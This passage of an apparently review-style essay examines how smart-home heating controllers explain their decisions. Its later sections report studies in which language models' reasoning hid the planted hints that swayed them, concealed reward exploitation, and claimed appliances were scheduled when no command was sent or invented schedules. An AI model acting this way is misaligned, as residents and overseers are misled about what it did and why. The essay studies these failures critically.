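The main reported improvement over LIME, 0.478 against 0.311, comes from the greenhouse data alone. LIME is also a weak baseline for this task, since it uses only the current inputs and the reason for a predictive controller's action often lies in the forecast. On the building data, the best competing method was a neural network, which scored 0.324.

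Calibration means choosing the thresholds for the multipliers separately for each system, and the researchers measured the results on data they had not used for calibration. The rise from 0.394 to 0.894 suggests that the original thresholds often picked out the wrong limits. But the researchers also report that using thresholds from another system lowered the building test result by no more than 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the large gain. Until someone repeats the test, the figure of about 0.88 is best treated as a promising result from one paper.

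The language model may also do more than improve the style. In 67 greenhouse cases, the method put a correct cause first 71 per cent of the time with a fixed template and 90 per cent with GPT-4o. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that the model adds fluency without changing the causal reasoning. If so, it is odd that replacing the template with GPT-4o changed how often a correct cause came first.

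Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) rated the explanations an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness. They hardly agreed with one another about accuracy, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The paper's main results also include a column headed F, for faithfulness, in which the method scores 0.312 on the greenhouse and 0.000 on the building. This is not faithfulness in the sense of stating the causes that produced the decision. The paper defines it as

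F = statements supported by the current state or the multipliers ÷ all statements in the explanation.

A true statement about tomorrow's weather therefore lowers the score, and a method that only repeats the current readings can score 1. Naagarajan and colleagues defend their low scores on these grounds, which is reasonable for the greenhouse. The defence is weaker for the building, where the controller has firm limits and the method relies on multipliers. The definition counts statements that the multipliers support, so forecasts alone cannot explain a score of zero.

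The method is better at explaining limits than trade-offs. In the worked example, it would remove the comfort penalty and solve again. The controller would then choose 19 °C, discomfort would rise to 12 units, and the resulting explanation would be that the heating ran to keep the house comfortable. The method would stop without testing cost, so the resident would learn why the house was warmer than 19 °C but not why it was cooler than 21 °C. The researchers list trade-offs between energy and comfort as future work.

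### Splitting the reward of a learned controller

A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually predicts the total reward that will follow each action, but that one number does not show what the reward is for. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed splitting the reward into types that people understand. The controller then predicts each type separately, and the predictions add up to the total.

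Subtracting the predictions for one action from those for another gives a reward difference explanation. Suppose a learned controller compares 20 °C with 21 °C and predicts these differences in euros:

| Reward type | Difference from choosing 20 °C |
|---|---|
| Energy | +0.60 |
| Peak power charge | +0.25 |
| Comfort | −0.30 |
| Wear on the heat pump | −0.10 |

The gains exceed the losses by 45 cents, so the controller chooses 20 °C. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such lists may become less informative as the number of types grows. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. Here the energy saving alone is 60 cents and the losses total 40 cents, so "it saves enough energy to make up for the discomfort and the wear" is a sufficient explanation, even though the peak charge is also an advantage.

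Each difference adds up all the controller's predictions for the future, so it does not show when the discomfort would occur. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) predicts the outcomes of chosen and rejected actions step by step. In a home, this could show that a lower setpoint saves money tonight but leaves the bathroom cold at seven the next morning.

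Many existing controllers have a reward that is not divided into named parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives the reward's code to a language model and prompts it to return the parts and a short name for each. This is convenient, but somebody should check that the parts add up to the original reward. A wrong name would also mislead a resident, even if the numbers were correct.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine rewards split into separate terms with other kinds of explanation. In buildings, researchers have used split rewards for training. *PIRS* (2026) divides its controller's reward into energy, comfort and grid terms, each with a fixed weight, but does not use them to explain decisions. Doing so would require predicting each term's future value separately for the chosen and rejected actions.

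The comfort term in *PIRS* shows why the parts of a trade-off may need explaining too. It uses a standard model of how people lose heat, with fixed assumptions about air movement, physical activity and clothing. The model assumes that people wear light clothes from June to September and clothes with twice the insulation in every other month. A resident in a T-shirt on 1 October would therefore feel colder than the controller's comfort score indicates.

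### Whose preference a weight expresses

A serious objection to this view is that the weights may not express anybody's preferences. In the Indiana house, engineers hand-tuned the factor that reduced the value of comfort at night. Ruddick and colleagues set their penalty at €5 to discourage discomfort strongly, not because residents had said they would pay that much. Wu and colleagues say that conventional home controllers typically represent household preferences with manually designed parameters. In their tests, the predictive controller held 27 °C, at the same cost, for both a simulated household that cared about price and one that cared about comfort.

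Zhan and Cao (2019), in *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, add that choosing the right weights is hard without knowing how the objectives affect one another. They apply the same kind of gain-and-loss explanation to a learned controller for a simulated robot.

If an installer chose the weight given to comfort against savings, the explanation "the saving was not worth the discomfort" presents the installer's guess as a judgement about the resident's life. The explanation should include who set the weight and when, as it would for a landlord's or grid operator's rule.

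Sukkerd and colleagues reply that some mismatch is inevitable, because people's preferences change and software learns them imperfectly. They see this as a reason to show people the alternatives. Their experiment supports this view, but a resident who spots a bad weight also needs a way to change it.

Asking residents to approve each plan avoids some of the problem, though approval may depend on how the software presents the plan. Wu and colleagues used a language model to play household members, who accepted 77.1 per cent of plans that came with personalised explanations. When the same plans came with generic explanations, acceptance fell to 37.1 per cent. The decisions were simulated, but the drop is a reason not to treat approval as proof that the weights are right.

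A controller could also work out a weight from simple choices. In the worked example, it could ask whether the resident would pay 60 cents to have the house at 20 °C instead of 19 °C for the evening, and then whether they would pay another 60 cents for 21 °C. If the resident answers "yes" and then "no", the weight is in the range that leads to 20 °C.

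## The view that the controller itself should be readable

Anyone can check the controller in the worked example by hand because it only compares three totals, but that isn't possible with a neural network or a predictive controller that compares thousands of plans. Supporters of readable controllers argue that an explanation added to such a complex system can be wrong, and that nobody would need one if the controller were simple enough to follow.

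### Rudin's argument, applied to a home

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case for readable models, mostly with examples from courts, lending and medicine. Rudin starts from the premise that an explanation, meaning a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque one, cannot be completely accurate. An imitation that matched the original in every case could replace it. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

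An imitation can also predict a controller's decision correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a learned controller turns down the heating when electricity is expensive, which in Belgium is often around seven in the evening. An imitation might use the rule "it turns down the heating at seven" and be right almost every day. It would be wrong on a windy evening when electricity is cheap, and even when it was right, it would give residents the wrong reason.

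This premise does not apply to every added explanation. An explanation layer that reruns a predictive controller with 21 °C instead of 20 °C gets its total from the controller itself, not from an imitation of it. The argument is therefore stronger against simplified models of a neural network than against comparisons that use the controller's own formula. Rudin also doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough, because the easiest change for one person may be hard for another.

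Another premise is that readable models need not perform worse, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than, say, the pixels of an image. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Most of a home's inputs, such as temperatures, prices and times, are meaningful in this sense. But Rudin's evidence comes from single predictions, whereas a heating controller makes a series of decisions that affect one another, so the premise needs separate testing in homes.

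Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes examples. One degree of heating for three hours is probably low-stakes too, except in the home of someone who is frail. Troubleshooting matters in any home, because an installer who finds an opaque controller with an explanation layer on top has two systems to debug.

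People can also see what a readable controller leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and that some judges may not know this. With a readable heating rule, a resident with a sick child could see that the rule doesn't account for illness, and override it.

### How TreeC grows a small tree

Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2023), in *TreeC*, introduced a way to produce readable home controllers automatically. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is it below 5 °C outside?", that ends in an action. TreeC represents the whole tree as a list of numbers. A tree with N tests needs

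N inputs + N thresholds + (N + 1) actions = 3N + 1 numbers,

because N tests lead to N + 1 possible endings, called leaves. The method starts with 20 tests, so it has 61 numbers to choose. It does so by trial and error:

1. It generates a group of trees with different numbers.
2. It lets each tree run a simulated home and adds up the costs, including any penalties for discomfort or an undercharged car.
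3. It uses the trees with the lowest totals to choose the numbers for the next group, and repeats this for many generations.
4. It runs the whole search five times from different starting points and keeps the best tree, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre one.
5. It prunes the winner.

The original version pruned only leaves that the simulation had never reached. Ruddick's later version, used for the 500 simulated Belgian homes, also removed a leaf if doing so kept the total for the training year within €5 of the unpruned tree's. The trees printed in the thesis have between zero and four tests each.

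Finding small trees takes a lot of computing. For each Belgian home, the method tried 300,000 trees, which took almost six days on average on 100 processor cores. It also needs a reasonably accurate simulation of the home before it can start. Rudin anticipates this kind of burden, and argues that for important decisions a flawed model is worse.

### Reading a decision off a tree

One of the Belgian homes is a detached house with solar panels and an insulated roof. These are the trees for three of its devices:

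| Device | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Is it below 4.8 °C outside? | Meet the highest minimum temperature of the next 12 hours | Meet the highest minimum of the next 30 minutes |
| Cooling | Does electricity cost less than €0.16 per kWh? | Meet the lowest maximum of the next 7.5 hours | Only stop the house from warming too fast |
| Car charger | Will someone be at home, awake or asleep, in 30 minutes? | Charge at 1.96 to 2.27 kW | Charge at 1.19 kW |

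Suppose it is 11 p.m. and 3 °C outside, after several days that averaged 5 °C. The residents are asleep and get up at seven. Under the study's comfort formula, the house may cool to 16 °C while they sleep but must be at least 19.2 °C once they are up. Because the outdoor temperature is below the 4.8 °C threshold, the controller uses the highest minimum indoor temperature required over the next 12 hours and holds the house at 19.2 °C all night. If it were 6 °C outside, the controller would allow 16 °C until shortly before seven.

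If a resident asks why the heating ran at 3 a.m., the complete answer is therefore that it was colder than 4.8 °C outside and the house had to be at 19.2 °C within 12 hours.

Some behaviour becomes clear only from reading several trees together. The car charger never uses its full 3.7 kW, which avoids peaks in demand. It also tends to charge faster when the water heater is off. Neither tree contains a rule for taking turns, but the pattern arises because both use the same test of whether someone will be home.

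### Deciding by ranked arguments

Residents and building managers can also write a readable controller themselves, as a set of arguments ranked by priority. In *A Methodology for Applying Decision Policies Into Smart Buildings*, Spanoudakis, Krinakis and Kolokotsa did this for a university building in Crete using Gorgias, a framework for reasoning with arguments. The building contains offices, but the same conflicts arise in homes.

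In Gorgias, an argument is a rule with conditions and a conclusion. Two arguments conflict if their conclusions are opposite. A priority rule can make one take precedence, unless a further priority rule reverses the order. Priority rules can also have conditions, so the system can express "energy saving comes first, except in computer rooms".

In one of the researchers' test cases, an office is at 23 °C and its occupant wants 21 °C. The cooler is running, the motion sensor has detected someone, and the building is in energy-saving mode.

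| Argument | Whose policy | Conclusion | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is warmer than the occupant wants | Occupant | Keep the cooler on | Yes |
| Saving mode is on | Energy | Switch it off | Yes |
| Saving mode is on, but the room is outside 19–26 °C | Energy | Keep it on | No, it is 23 °C |
| Nobody is moving in the room | Energy | Switch it off | No |
| High carbon dioxide suggests a fire | Emergency | Switch it off | No |

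Two conflicting arguments apply. The building's managers have ranked the energy policy above the occupant's, and the exception for computer rooms does not apply to an office, so the cooler turns off. The winning argument and its priority also serve as the explanation, which is that saving mode is on and outranks the occupant's preference.

Anyone who can read the rules can work out what would have changed the result. At 27 °C, the third argument would have applied and beaten the second, because the energy policy ranks it higher. In a computer room at 23 °C, the occupant would have won.

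However, the occupant sees prewritten sentences instead of the rules. The software selects these sentences using the labels of the winning arguments. If a manager changed the upper limit from 26 to 25 °C and forgot to update the sentence, the system would apply the new limit while the explanation still gave the old one. Spanoudakis and colleagues ran ten scenarios and confirmed that the system followed its policies, but they did not test whether occupants understood the explanations. They leave explaining why the system rejected the other options to future work.

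A ranked system also doesn't weigh its goals against each other. If energy saving ranks above comfort, the system puts it first whether the saving is two cents or two euros. The controller in the worked example compares the amounts, and a ranked system could make the same choices only if somebody wrote the amounts into its conditions.

### What readability costs

Ruddick's thesis compares TreeC with model predictive control, reinforcement learning and simple fixed rules. The first two rows cover a simulated house and give each controller's average gap from the best result in each of six two-week tests. Lower is better in every row except the third.

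| Test | TreeC | Predictive | Learned | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated house: extra cost per m² | €0.033 | €0.037 | €0.266 | €0.208 |
| Same house: extra discomfort, in kelvin-hours | 0.42 | 2.91 | 24.41 | 6.05 |
| 500 simulated homes: yearly saving over fixed rules | €82.50 | €116.60 | not tested | – |
| Laboratory: electricity bill for 48 days | €171.70 | €172.80 | €216.10 | €171.70 |

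The single house had floor heating and a heat pump. The best tree was very simple and held the temperature at about 21.2 °C, just above the 21 °C minimum for when people were home. The predictive controller sometimes let the house cool to nearly 20 °C while it was empty, but gained nothing by it. Conditions favoured both controllers, because TreeC had trained on the same simulated house in the two weeks before each test and the predictive controller had perfect forecasts.

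With realistic forecasts in 500 homes, the predictive controller saved about €34 a year more than TreeC, where the average bill under fixed rules was €2,021. Ruddick and colleagues attribute this to its better use of hourly prices, though TreeC was slightly better at avoiding expensive peaks. Average discomfort was similar for all controllers, at 26 to 31 kelvin-hours a year, but the worst home had 55 under TreeC and as many as 111 under the others. Cars left with less than 65 per cent charge in 6.6 per cent of sessions under the predictive controller, compared with 0.7 per cent under TreeC. Many households might accept a €34 higher bill for a more reliably charged car, even if they never read TreeC's decision trees.

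The real-world test took place in a laboratory that reproduced the electrical circuits of four houses. The batteries and solar panels were real, but heaters stood in for the household's appliances and the car. No one lived there, and the controllers did not run any heating, so the test did not measure discomfort. The researchers moved each controller to a different house every day to make the comparison fair.

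TreeC and the predictive controller did no better than fixed rules, for different reasons. TreeC had trained on data from January to March. In one house it had learned to charge the battery from midnight until three in the afternoon, which may make sense in winter. In spring, this rule meant buying power that the solar panels would have supplied for free. According to a later simulation, replacing the rule would have saved €10.50.

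Ruddick lists early detection of errors as one advantage of readable controllers. This rule was readable before the experiment began, but it stayed in use until the end. Its readability did help the researchers find the cause afterwards.

The predictive controller had bugs. After a gap in the measurements, its forecaster received the previous day's readings in the wrong order and predicted solar power in the middle of the night. The controller then charged the car too fast, which caused most of a €2.20 increase in that day's bill. Ruddick writes that such errors would have been hard to notice without a simulation for comparison, which supports Rudin's point about troubleshooting.

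The learned controller had only 12 days in each house. In an earlier simulation, a similar controller took almost 19 weeks to come close to predictive control, so the learned controller's high bill is mainly evidence that it learns slowly.

None of these tests isolates the effect of readability, because the controllers also differ in their forecasts and training. A 2022 competition to manage home batteries came closer to doing so. Scores measured cost, emissions and strain on the grid relative to having no battery, so lower was better. TreeC came seventh with 0.853, while a team that trained a neural network with a similar kind of search came second with 0.812. Ruddick thinks the network did better because it could represent more complex behaviour.

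### When the tree grows too large

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) trained decision trees to imitate a learned heat pump controller. They observe that good performance often requires deep, full trees, which are harder to read. Each extra level roughly doubles the size of a full tree, so it has 3 tests at two levels and 31 at five.

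They therefore add tests only where the tree's choices differ most from the learned controller's. With enough tests, these uneven trees came closer to the learned controller's performance than full trees of the same size. The researchers assume that a tree with fewer tests is easier to read, but they did not check this with readers.

Rudin replies that a model can be large while each explanation stays short. A lender might have hundreds of possible grounds for refusing a loan, but an applicant needs to see only one that applied. Likewise, any decision from a full 31-test tree involves just five tests. That is enough for a resident asking about something the house did last night, but an installer checking that no branch does something absurd in a cold snap still has to read all 32 leaves.

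A decision tree that imitates a learned controller could run the home in its place. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), a learned controller outperformed the trees that imitated it. The simplified tree ignored the demand and price forecasts that the controller used, so it only partly explained the controller's decisions. But it outperformed the building's existing policy, and the paper suggests using it directly if people want a transparent system. The tree would then accurately explain the home's decisions, though ignoring the forecasts may still cost money.

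### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

A test such as "is tomorrow's solar forecast above 5 kWh?" is easy to read, but the forecast may come from a model that nobody can follow. TreeC mostly avoids this by using measurements and published prices, except in its test for whether someone will be home. In the simulations, the researchers assigned each home one of seven standard daily schedules, and the test takes its answer from that schedule. In a real home with such a schedule, a parent who is up with a baby at 3 a.m. would count as asleep.

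Supporters can reply that the tree at least shows which input to check. If the car is charging slowly, its owner can see that the schedule wrongly lists the house as empty, and correct it. Designers can also restrict a tree to inputs that people can verify, though this may mean giving up useful forecasts.

### Why this rule and not another

A readable rule does not show why the designer chose it. The controller in the worked example can itself become a short list of rules. For an evening with the same weather, and at least 1.5 kW available for the heat pump, these give exactly the same decisions:

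- If nobody is home, hold 19 °C.
- Otherwise, if electricity costs less than €0.20 per kWh and at least 2 kW is available, hold 21 °C.
- Otherwise, if electricity costs less than €0.60, hold 20 °C.
- Otherwise, hold 19 °C.

At €0.40, the third rule applies and the house stays at 20 °C. The rules are easier to follow than the formula, but they don't show the weight of €0.10 per unit of discomfort that was used to set their two prices. If an installer doubled the weight, the prices would become €0.40 and €1.20, and a resident could not tell from the list that the installer had decided comfort was worth more.

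TreeC's thresholds were set by a search, not chosen by a person. Ruddick describes the rule for heating below 4.8 °C as a precaution against discomfort, which is plausible, but the search selected it only because trees that contained it scored well. Another search might have found a different tree that scored almost the same. Rudin regards this instability as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most understandable of several equally good models.

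Designers could also store the objective and its weights with the tree. The pruning step already partly explains "why 4.8?", because removing that test would have raised the total for the training year to more than €5 above the unpruned tree's. Since that total includes the penalty for discomfort, a resident would also need to know how high the researchers had set the penalty.

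## Whether the explanation matches the computation

If a home runs on a short list of rules, residents can read the list itself, as Rudin recommends. In most other homes, one program makes the decision and another describes it afterwards. The description can be fluent and match the log but still give a reason that had no effect on what the home did.

### Faithful, plausible and complete

Researchers who study language models also call an explanation faithful only if its stated causes produced the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes its definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote in 2020 that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

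A plausible explanation is one that sounds right to someone who knows the subject. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on controlling the heater and fan of a small box. Every minute, a model received the current and target temperatures and returned a heater level, a fan command and its reasons. The more capable models gave coherent reasons that fitted the physics, but the paper acknowledges that this text may not reflect how a model reached its output. For example, a model could write that it chose its heater level because the box was cold when it had only repeated its last setting.

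Completeness is how many of the causes an explanation covers. "Electricity was expensive" can be a faithful answer even if it leaves out the weather forecast, and few residents would want every cause. Omissions can still mislead, which is why *Counterfactual Simulation Training* includes a prompt that warns models against inventing reasons or omitting anything causally important. If a landlord's cap held the flat at 19 °C, an answer that mentioned only the price would mislead the resident.

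*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. *RFEval* (2026) combines a check of this kind with a requirement that the reasoning, explanation and answer agree. Agreement alone proves little, because a program that always gives the weather as its reason is consistent even when the weather didn't affect its decision.

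### Two rules that fit the same log

SmartEx searches the log for the rule behind an event. For this search, Sadeghi and colleagues assume that no rules duplicate or contradict each other, but two rules can fit the same event even when this assumption holds.

Suppose a bathroom has an electric heater. The landlord's rule turns it off when the price of electricity rises above €0.35 per kilowatt-hour, and the resident's rule turns it off when the window opens. The rules have different conditions but never give opposite commands.

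| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | Electricity price rises to €0.40 |
| 18:00:01 | Heater turns off |
| 18:04:30 | Resident turns the heater back on |
| 18:06:10 | Window opens |
| 18:06:11 | Heater turns off |

The resident asks why the heater went off at 18:06. The window rule turned it off, not the landlord's rule, which triggers only when the price rises, and the price had risen six minutes earlier. But SmartEx checks whether a rule's conditions were true before the event, not which of them had just changed. The price was still above €0.35 at 18:06, so both rules pass this check, and the published procedure does not specify which one to return.

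If the explanation gives the landlord's rule, the resident will read that the landlord set a price rule and that electricity costs €0.40. Both facts are true, but the resident may then complain to the landlord even though the window was the cause.

Choosing the rule whose condition changed last would solve this case but not every case. If someone had disabled the window rule that morning and then switched off the heater by hand at 18:06:11, the log could look the same, and the search would then return a rule that never ran. Any surviving Home Assistant traces would settle both cases.

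### Two weights that lead to the same temperature

So far the worked example has used a weight of €0.10 per unit of discomfort, but the residents cannot see this weight, and an installer might have set it to €0.25.

| Temperature held | Total at €0.10 | Total at €0.25 | Within the grid limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | €2.40 | €2.40 | No |
| 20 °C | €2.10 | €2.55 | Yes |
| 19 °C | €2.40 | €4.20 | Yes |

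With a comfort weight of €0.10, the controller selects 20 °C even without the grid operator's limit. With a weight of €0.25, it would select 21 °C, but the limit holds it to 20 °C. The household then saves €0.60 on electricity but loses comfort valued at €0.75 at that weight, for a net loss of €0.15.

Both homes have the same log, which contains a price of €0.40, a limit of 1.6 kW, sensor readings and a setpoint of 20 °C. The log is consistent with both "The grid operator's limit kept your house at 20 °C" and "The controller would have chosen 20 °C anyway". Software that writes explanations from this log has to guess between them, and the limit is the most conspicuous entry.

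Records from other evenings can narrow down the weight. For example, if electricity cost €0.30 and no limit applied, the controller would choose 21 °C with a weight of €0.25 and 20 °C with a weight of €0.10. Comparing evenings works only if the weight stayed the same, but the predictive controller in Indiana recalculated its weight every twelve hours. Storing the weight with each decision is much easier, since it is a single number.

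### Scores for the forecast and scores for the choice

A common way to explain a learned model is to give each input a score. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group, start from the model's average output and add the inputs one at a time. An input's score is the change it makes, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The scores account for the whole output:

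output = average output + sum of the scores.

Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, combined these scores with GPT-3.5 to explain the cooling of a simulated office in Tucson, Arizona. One neural network predicted the room's temperature and another the power needed to cool it. The controller then tried all 25 combinations of whole-degree setpoints from 22 to 26 °C for the next two hours, and chose the one with the lowest total of

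cooling power + (power above the limit)².

The limit was normally 5,000 watts, which the office rarely if ever reached. When the grid was short of power, the limit fell to between 750 and 1,750 watts for an hour. Exceeding it by 100 watts would add 10,000 to the total, so cooling the room in advance could be worthwhile.

The Shapley values explain the two forecasts. In one example, the power forecast starts from an average of 1,545 watts. The outdoor temperature of 37.2 °C adds 680, while the high setpoint and the empty room subtract 114 and 99. Two smaller scores bring the forecast to about 2,065 watts. GPT-3.5's description wrongly gives the 1,545-watt average as the forecast.

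None of the scores explains the choice of setpoint, which came from comparing 25 totals. The stated reason for that choice comes from a template. If a low limit is coming and the next hour's setpoint is below 26 °C, GPT-3.5 writes that the controller is precooling the building for the event. The software is matching a pattern of inputs and outputs, much as SmartEx does with a log.

The stated reason, "An event is coming", is probably right in this case, because the controller's total includes no comfort term and 26 °C should give the lowest total whenever the limit is high. But it does not explain much. In August, a low limit was approaching in 90 of the 744 hours, and the controller precooled in only 16 of them. The same reason was just as true in the other 74, so the difference must lie in the totals, which the explanation does not compare.

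Zhang and Chen report that GPT-3.5 sorted all 744 hours into the correct scenario. This shows that the model could apply the two criteria in its template, but not that it had found the cause. They also checked the explanations for the first three days and judged them correct.

The language model gave an invented cause for a score that looked odd. On 1 August, strong sunshine lowered the forecast of cooling power by 302 watts, although sunshine normally warms a room. GPT-3.5's explanation was that solar energy might be offsetting the consumption. But the network predicted how much cooling the room needed, and generating electricity from solar panels would not reduce that need. A strange score can be a sign that a network has learned something wrong, and the invented reason made this one look sensible.

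An operator could also ask what would happen without precooling. GPT-3.5 replied that power use might exceed the limit and lead to penalties. The controller's own networks could have predicted the power use in watts, but Zhang and Chen do not report running them for this answer.

Shapley values can explain a choice if they are calculated for the choice itself. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies them to a learned controller for industrial compressed air. The controller's neural network chooses the action directly, so the Shapley values describe that action.

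The same calculation is possible in the worked example. Suppose it starts with the controller holding an empty house at 19 °C with no grid limit, then adds the facts that someone is home and that the limit applies.

| | Weight €0.10 | Weight €0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Someone is home | +1.0 °C | +1.5 °C |
| Grid limit | 0 °C | −0.5 °C |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | 20 °C |

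The scores now distinguish the two homes, but the half degree in the right-hand column is an average. The limit lowers the temperature by a full degree in an occupied house and has no effect in an empty one, so telling a resident "the limit lowered your temperature by half a degree" would misstate the size of the effect.

Many learned controllers also contain a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. Explanations that split the reward into energy, comfort and other parts rely on such predictions. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) compared a critic's predictions for 470 possible actions in a simulated four-zone building with what happened when they ran each action. The two correlated almost perfectly (0.9995), but the critic identified the best action in only 7 of 30 situations.

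Both results can be true because some situations turn out worse than others whatever the controller does. A critic can predict these large differences between situations well and still predict the small differences between actions poorly. A resident who asks "why this rather than that?" is asking about two actions in the same situation, and this critic was unreliable at comparing those.

### Reasons written by language models

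A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text looks like a trace of the computation, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output, and the written steps may not have led to the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation matches its computation by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

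Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their explanations mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the study's main result as a rate below 20 per cent, which may differ from Young's figures because the rate varied between hints.

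Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the type of hint. Bigger models were not consistently more faithful.

| Planted hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
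|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two ways of judging gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent.

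The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is more worrying for a home. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An explanation layer that shows residents only the final answer could therefore omit a cause that the model had included in its reasoning.

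In Young's test, the hint that models acknowledged least often was a supposed earlier answer. A model that plans a home's heating every evening may have yesterday's plan as a similar hint. If it copies that plan but then writes about today's prices, the resident gets a sensible reason that had no influence on the decision. Nobody in these studies tested a home, so we don't know how often this happens.

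Written reasoning can also contain mistakes that do not affect the result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model makes an error in its written steps but reaches the right answer without correcting the text. Checking only the heating plan would not reveal such an error, and anyone who relied on the explanation to understand the plan would learn something false.

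*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that earlier studies found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs written reasoning to fit three appliances around 48 half-hourly prices, so its explanation of that schedule is more likely to be faithful. Turning down a heater when electricity is expensive requires no written reasoning, so the text may have no effect on the decision.

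It also helps to give the calculation to a separate tool instead of having the language model work it out in text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested eight models on four sets of tasks and measured how far their final answers failed to follow from their own intermediate results. When a separate tool did the final calculation, this gap nearly disappeared in most cases. In a home, the language model could pass the resident's wishes to an optimiser, which would choose the schedule. The reasons for the schedule would then be in a calculation that someone can repeat.

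### When a home agent's words and actions differ

In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had five language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger using British half-hourly electricity prices. The models had to choose start times and send them through a scheduling tool. On ordinary days, all five achieved typical costs close to the best possible when they could use structured commands.

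When a deadline left no spare time, the explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly stated that the job had to be done by 06:30, but their schedules started it half an hour too late. A resident who read either explanation would have had no reason to check the schedule.

In another version of the test, where the models had to write their commands as ordinary text, Claude failed in half of its runs with all three appliances. Its failures were more concentrated in a simpler task with one appliance. In 89 per cent of the failed one-appliance runs, it told the user that the appliance was scheduled but sent no command. Some models also invented schedules for impossible requests. Qwen-3 did so in seven runs and Llama-3.3 in six.

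Jonah and colleagues recommend an independent program that checks every schedule against the deadlines and power limits before any device starts. This would catch the late start and the missing command, but not a false reason for a valid schedule. For example, a model could copy last night's plan and then write, "I chose 1 a.m. because electricity is cheapest then." Their tests compare what a model wrote with what it did, but do not show whether the stated reason influenced the action.

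*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between cases where an agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning and cases where its action doesn't follow from its conclusion. Wang tested this in a poker simulator that supplied a correct action for every decision. In 13.9 per cent of decisions, Haiku, a small Anthropic model, contradicted a rule it had just restated, nearly always by playing more cautiously than the rule required. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced the figure to 6.8 per cent, so part of the problem was hedging rather than an inability to follow the rule.

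### Replaying the decision

The simplest test is to rerun the same version of the controller on the recorded inputs, with the devices disconnected. If it makes a different decision, the record is missing something that affected the original one.

A replay can reach the same decision as the original run with the wrong weight, so a match doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. In a home whose real weight is €0.25, for example, a replay with €0.10 also gives 20 °C. This match would seem to confirm both the wrong weight and the wrong explanation of the grid limit. The replay therefore has to use the weight from the original run.

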